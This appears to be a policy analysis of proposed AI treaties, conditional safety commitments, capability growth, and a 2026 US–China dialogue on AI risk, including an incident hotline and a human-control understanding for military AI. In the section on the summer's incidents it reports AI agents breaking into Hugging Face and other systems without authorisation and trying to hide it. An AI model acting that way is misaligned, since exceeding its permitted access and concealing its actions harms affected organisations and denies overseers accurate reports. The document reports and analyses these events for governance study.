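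Reaching an agreement can also be slow. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the deal that limited the programme came thirteen years later. Iran initially kept to the deal even after the United States withdrew, according to International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, but complied less as American sanctions tightened.

MIRI's draft would let any party respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions, then cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues think that spelling this out would deter cheating, but countries with nuclear weapons would find it hard to believe such a promise from each other.

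Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also mentions a stronger form of enforcement, in which each side holds keys that the other's AI chips need to work. Withholding a key would be far quicker than imposing sanctions. But this arrangement would also give each side control over much of the other's economy, and few governments are likely to accept that until they are very frightened of AI.

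### Three designs

| | Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | Scher and colleagues (2025) | Finke (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Audits above a training threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Entry into force, whatever AI can do by then | Entry into force |
| Limits | Oversight of models, security and management | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval needed above 10²², limits on research | A cap on training, which the parties raise in steps |
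| Parties | Countries in a network of AI safety institutes | The United States and China, each with a veto, then as many others as possible | NATO members and China |
| Change or exit | Terms that adapt to new research | No end date, 12 months' notice to leave | 5 years with a possible 2-year extension, 4 months' notice to leave |

The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues requires the least from governments that are unsure about the danger, because development continues unless a system fails an audit. Its weakness is that it relies on auditors to recognise a dangerous system with today's tests. Also, none of the seven AI safety institutes or similar bodies that Scholefield and colleagues list, all set up by early 2025, is in China.

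Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a warning, because nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and once a dangerous one exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. Their draft agreement would limit training to about a third of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. That deadline looks optimistic, since their timetable puts the registration of the smallest such groups in the second year.

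Other proposals set the threshold for regulation at values from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Negotiators could agree to ban dangerous training and still spend years deciding where to set the threshold.

Finke accepts a similar cap but focuses on how it ends. A new organisation would use the five years to propose conditions under which the parties could safely raise the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement or let it lapse. A fixed term may attract governments that would never accept a permanent ban. Finke concedes that companies might use the time to prepare to race when the agreement expires, and that everyone who wants to influence the decision would know when to try.

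The two notice periods guard against different dangers. Finke's four months is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the right to withdraw. MIRI's twelve months would give inspectors time to remove or disable the departing country's chips so it could not race. A country with a strong reason to leave seems unlikely to cooperate.

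All of these designs still depend on governments recognising the significance of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their design does not exist, and Finke's design assumes that governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The drafts could save time once that political will exists.

### Promises that take effect later

A conditional commitment may be possible before governments are that worried. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Someone who thinks this capability is decades away gives up little by accepting the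 promise, and someone who expects it next year gets protection when it is needed. Two governments could make a similar bargain without first agreeing on how fast AI will advance.

People may make such promises because they demand little at first, then drop them when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, so this change is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises.

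Anthropic's example counts less against a treaty. Its promise did not bind its rivals, so it would have become harder to keep as they caught up. A mutual promise removes some of that pressure. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted a defence that both superpowers might have wanted, and it lasted thirty years before the United States withdrew in 2002. But a government that concludes its rival is cheating, or that a third country is about to overtake both, would have much the same reason to abandon its promise as Anthropic had.

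Conditional commitments also save less time than they seem to. If two governments promise to stop at a certain capability but have no inspectors when a system reaches it, they still have to spend a year or more building verification. To avoid this delay, they would have to start the inspections and the register of chips when they sign, and leave only the limits on training until later. Accepting these obligations from the start might deter some governments, but it would make the signatures of the others more credible.

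### How far AI could advance during the talks

METR's measure of the longest software task that an AI model can complete gives a rough idea of what delay might mean. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months.

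The table applies this to two intervals from the ozone and climate talks. The last column starts from the 3.1 hours that METR recorded for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026.

| Interval | Doublings | Growth | A 3.1-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 months, from the report of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol | 7 | 128-fold | About 400 hours, or ten working weeks |
| 4 years, from the climate testimony of 1988 to the climate convention | 12 | About 4,000-fold | About 12,700 hours, or six working years |

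So even if negotiators matched the speed of the Montreal Protocol, the AI systems they regulated could be very different from those that prompted the talks.

This calculation illustrates the pace and is not a forecast. Small changes in the rate make a large difference over four years. The British institute's doubling time of 4.2 months gives growth of about 2,800-fold instead of 4,000-fold, and the seven months that METR found for the whole period from 2019 to 2025 gives only about 120-fold. Progress could also slow if money or electricity ran short, or speed up if AI took over more of the research. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, so nobody could yet confirm most of the growth in the table. A system that works alone for twice as long also does not become twice as dangerous. The treaty intervals are a loose guide too, because the ozone negotiators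 already had a framework convention when the 28 months began.

A second trend is that better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Over four years of talks, that would be a factor of 81. A model that at the start needed 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in their draft agreement, would need about 1.2 × 10²² by the end, barely above the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. They therefore want to restrict research into better methods too, though such research would be much harder to check than a data centre. Their draft also lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

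## The US–China dialogue on AI, April to December 2026

The draft treaties would require the United States and China to open their data centres to inspectors and limit how they train new models. In 2026 the two governments agreed only to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Even this was a large change, because at the start of the year they had held no formal talks on AI since the failed meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and the Trump administration had shown little interest in any.

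### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from the public in case hackers exploited it. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that people in government and the industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and health services. American and Chinese officials had quietly begun to discuss reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Jake Sullivan said the Trump administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

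Mythos showed that a model this capable could threaten any country's hospitals, and it also showed how far ahead the Americans were. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up. Mythos was not quite a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it had harmed nobody and Anthropic chose when to reveal it.

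Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the second day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between governments, according to an AFP report carried by TAG24.

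Chinese academics were cautiously hopeful. Fudan University (2026) said the summit had helped make US–China talks on AI more pragmatic. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the agenda might be broader than in 2024 and include, for example, AI's effect on young people's jobs. He also suggested discussing American chip export controls in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

The Chinese press had become more suspicious by July. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand after forming AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway, which it did in November.

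Americans were also suspicious of China, which had presented itself as the weaker party in earlier negotiations over World Trade Organization membership and cybersecurity and won terms that Washington later regretted. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that people around him were convinced AGI would transform the world and could not believe China was really concentrating on applications. Some wondered whether it had a secret AGI programme "hidden in the mountains". A government this suspicious will discount what its rival says about shared danger, so common knowledge of the danger is hard to establish even if both sides are sincere.

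### The summer's incidents

In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. The agents were supposed to be taking part in a safety exercise, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training its latest models, after the Associated Press and others reported that its agents had probed American government websites.

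These incidents were closer to focusing events than Mythos was, because they were sudden, they did some harm, and nobody had planned to announce them. They also involved systems acting outside their developers' control, which Chinese delegates in Geneva had treated as an academic worry two years earlier.

American politicians reacted mainly by investigating. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies at the end of the month. But Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The incidents led to no law limiting what AI developers may build, and voters in the November elections were mostly angry about data centres.

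In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and matched that commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. The commitments covered the easiest part of the plan, since a company can admit evaluators on its own but needs other companies to cooperate to slow the race.

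On 23 September, Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, and Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States. The US and Chinese governments had been preparing their own agreement on AI since May, so the briefing is very unlikely to have caused it.

### The September agreement

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the main talks on 20 September at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. According to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*, the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers needed to be more open with each other.

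Trump and Xi approved the result during the state visit, which ended on 25 September. Their governments agreed to keep exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold the next round of talks by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

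The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. The Trump administration had begun to use "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, so the name does not mean that either government believes superintelligence is near. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept using "artificial intelligence".

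The two governments counted the meetings differently. The Americans described the November session as the first, whereas the Chinese Commerce Ministry said the first had taken place in September, as part of the trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). China may have wanted to show that the dialogue was already under way. By its account, AI was also part of a negotiation about tariffs and investment.

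The two governments had overlapping but different aims for the dialogue. Bessent said that future sessions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for governing AI worldwide but wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak. The United States had repeatedly rejected a central UN role.

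Chinese delegates had brought up American export controls in Geneva, but the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides discussed AI in New York without mentioning them. Sun had recommended this in May, and it is probably the best evidence that Beijing had begun to see AI risk as worth discussing for its own sake. The evidence is weaker because the AI talks were part of a trade negotiation, so Chinese officials could complain about chips in another session.

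### What an incident channel needs

A hotline is useful only if the people who learn of an incident know that they should report it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the warnings. He thought a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent that gained access to computers in either country without permission.

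The Hugging Face break-in shows why the companies have to report first. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the American government could not have told Beijing who was behind the attack until nine days after it began, even with a perfect hotline. By then Chinese officials might have concluded that it was deliberate.

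Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but the affected country may be unable to tell which has happened. The channel is meant for reporting accidents, but an attacker would also claim that its attack was an accident. The receiving government would need a way to check the claim, perhaps using the developer's records, and those could reveal how the system works. Triolo similarly says that the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

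Reporting an accident is also embarrassing. It reveals to a rival that a company has lost control of its system, and may reveal what the system can do. Each government therefore has some reason to wait and hope that nobody notices. Unlike an inspection, a channel gives neither side a way to discover what the other has withheld.

Little of this appears to have been settled by the autumn. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The governments may have worked out more in private. Neither is publicly known to have used the channel, and in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

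Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. He said the United States leads, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A close race made agreement easier in the worked example of two countries, but McGuire saw it as an obstacle because it gives both countries a reason to keep racing.

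### Bessent's speech and the new chip rule

On 10 November Bessent described his hopes for the dialogue to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks were also meant to prevent misunderstandings. But he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

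China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same gathering that joint efforts to improve the governance of AI were indispensable, as etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026) reports.

The exchange on testing could matter more than the hotline, because the two governments still have no test for dangerous AI that both trust. But Bessent was describing something he expected, which China had not promised.

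Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. The new rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad and increased scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries through which smugglers might send them to China. Officials were under pressure because Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

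Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent was therefore in charge of both the dialogue with China and a department that helped draft new restrictions on China. He evidently saw no contradiction in this, though a Chinese official who already regards American safety proposals as a trap could easily see one.

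The controls may also be losing their value in negotiations. China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but Bessent said it was ordering few while it developed its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If Chinese companies do not want the chips the United States is willing to sell, offering more of them will not persuade Beijing to accept limits on AI. The demand for rented chips suggests, though, that these companies would still like better ones.

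### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The evening before, Xi had called on the region's governments to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) quotes a passage that was mainly an argument about growth, in which Xi spoke of new companies and of models that had reached millions of households.

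Xi emphasised the dangers of AI more in his meeting with Trump. According to the state news agency Xinhua, he said the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep the technology under human control (Rediff (2026)).

Trump told the summit that AI was the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and "almost completely good", though it had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that might control or stifle AI, and said the United States would not allow it. Interfax-Ukraine gives the fullest account of the speech.

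Trump sounded different on Fox News, where he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together, as long as it did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that they had agreed to some "joint guardrails", then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). These statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but will accept a private arrangement with Xi. But it is hard to see what such an arrangement could contain if it must not slow American companies at all.

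Bessent gave the most specific news the same day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The understanding is also much less solid than the Lima statement, which both governments published. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained which actions count as major, how much a person must do to be "involved", or how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

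News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that, after a further meeting with Vladimir Putin that day, the two presidents issued a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, so the declaration needed no new bargaining. A written statement on military AI would have needed new bargaining, and might have forced the two armies to disclose what they plan to automate.

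The American and Chinese armed forces both plan to use AI in warfare. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An officer's approval may not amount to a human decision if the officer spends only ten seconds on a list of targets.

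### What the two governments have agreed

| Understanding | How it became public | What it asks of them | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI (May and September) | Both governments announced it | To meet and discuss risks and benefits | The agenda after the first sessions |
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments announced it | To warn each other about serious incidents | What counts as serious, who staffs it, what follows a warning |
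| Exchange of testing methods (November) | Bessent said he expected it | To share ways of evaluating models before release | Whether China has agreed |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent described it in an interview | To keep people involved in major military actions | Which actions are major, and how to check |

Nothing in the table limits how capable AI systems may become, how much computing power developers may use to train them, or how soon companies may release them. The two governments have not agreed to limit the number of chips either owns, and neither has to let inspectors into its data centres. They have not promised to stop development at any stated capability, even one both would regard as dangerous. The military understanding comes closest to a limit, but it concerns how armies use AI and does not restrict what they build.

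### The weeks after Shenzhen

Trade talks moved quickly. A new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, said farm trade is an easier topic than AI or chips, and that early results on it could build trust (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

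Military officials also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the presidents had also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations.

The next session on AI was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government seems to have announced any results or confirmed that the session took place. A quiet meeting of experts on a sensitive subject would not necessarily produce an announcement, but both governments did publicise talks about farm exports.

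New quarrels had begun by then. On 30 November American agencies warned companies that China could seize their assets under new regulations if they obeyed American sanctions or export controls. Sky News Arabia reported on 2 December that China's Commerce Ministry had accused Washington of double standards. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

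The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it depends partly on the trade truce. This link has helped so far, because it gave the dialogue two senior officials who meet often and can speak for their presidents. But a dispute about rare metals could interrupt discussions about uncontrolled AI agents at a time when one side might need to explain an accident.

### Other responses

Other countries had less influence on events. The UN General Assembly restricted its scientific panel on AI to non-military uses, and planned the first session of its annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026. Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, points out that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology and that, because it seeks consensus, it tends to produce the weakest text that everyone will accept. The panel could still give smaller countries an account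 of AI's risks that was not written by Washington or Beijing.

At home, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. He had dismissed guardrails two weeks earlier, so the accord suggests that the incidents worried the White House. But it left the companies to police themselves and did not apply to companies in China.

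### Shared danger or advantage?

In May, Aalok Mehta saw almost no support in Washington for formal talks, but by the end of September the two governments had agreed to hold them. Officials on both sides now speak publicly about keeping AI under human control. China discussed the subject without demanding chips in return, at least in the same session. If changing a long-held negotiating position counts as recognising AI's significance, both governments have arguably done so.

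The United States and China conceded little in their talks. The autumn's only binding measure was the chip rule, which was meant to keep China behind. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies, since it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would expose its models to outsiders. It expects serious cooperation only after a crisis. Chatham House described the talks as being at a standstill, which is no longer true, but nothing since April contradicts the rest of its argument.

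The two governments recognise a shared danger from AI, but the dangers they name do not include the one that their own race might create. Bessent worries about terrorists and criminals who get hold of powerful models, and about agents that escape from anyone's control. The United States and China could work together against both while each continues to build the strongest systems it can. Keeping powerful models away from everyone else would even protect their joint lead, much as the partial test ban of 1963 suited the countries that already had the bomb.

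On 20 November, Bessent said that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His remarks show how easily fear of AI can intensify a race to develop it, since a government that fears its rival's systems has a reason to go faster. It would have a reason to slow down only if it feared its own systems, and the summer's incidents, which involved American models, gave the US government some grounds for that fear.

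China's views are harder to judge. Its leaders talk about human control and send senior officials to the talks, but their proposals would mostly give the UN more influence and developing countries more access to AI. If Sullivan is right that Beijing takes AGI less seriously than Washington does, China gives up little by sounding cautious about a technology it does not expect to build soon. Its caution is stronger evidence of concern if, as Remler argues, China trails only because it lacks computing power.

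More plausibly, both governments have begun to recognise a shared danger in accidents and in misuse by others, while each still sees the contest between them mainly as a source of advantage. That is enough for a hotline but would not be enough for a limit on training, because a president who believes that the winner takes everything has no reason to hold back as long as he expects to win. The channel could change this belief if the governments use it honestly. Neither would want to report that a laboratory had lost control of its best system, but such a report would give both sides the same evidence that leading the race can be dangerous.
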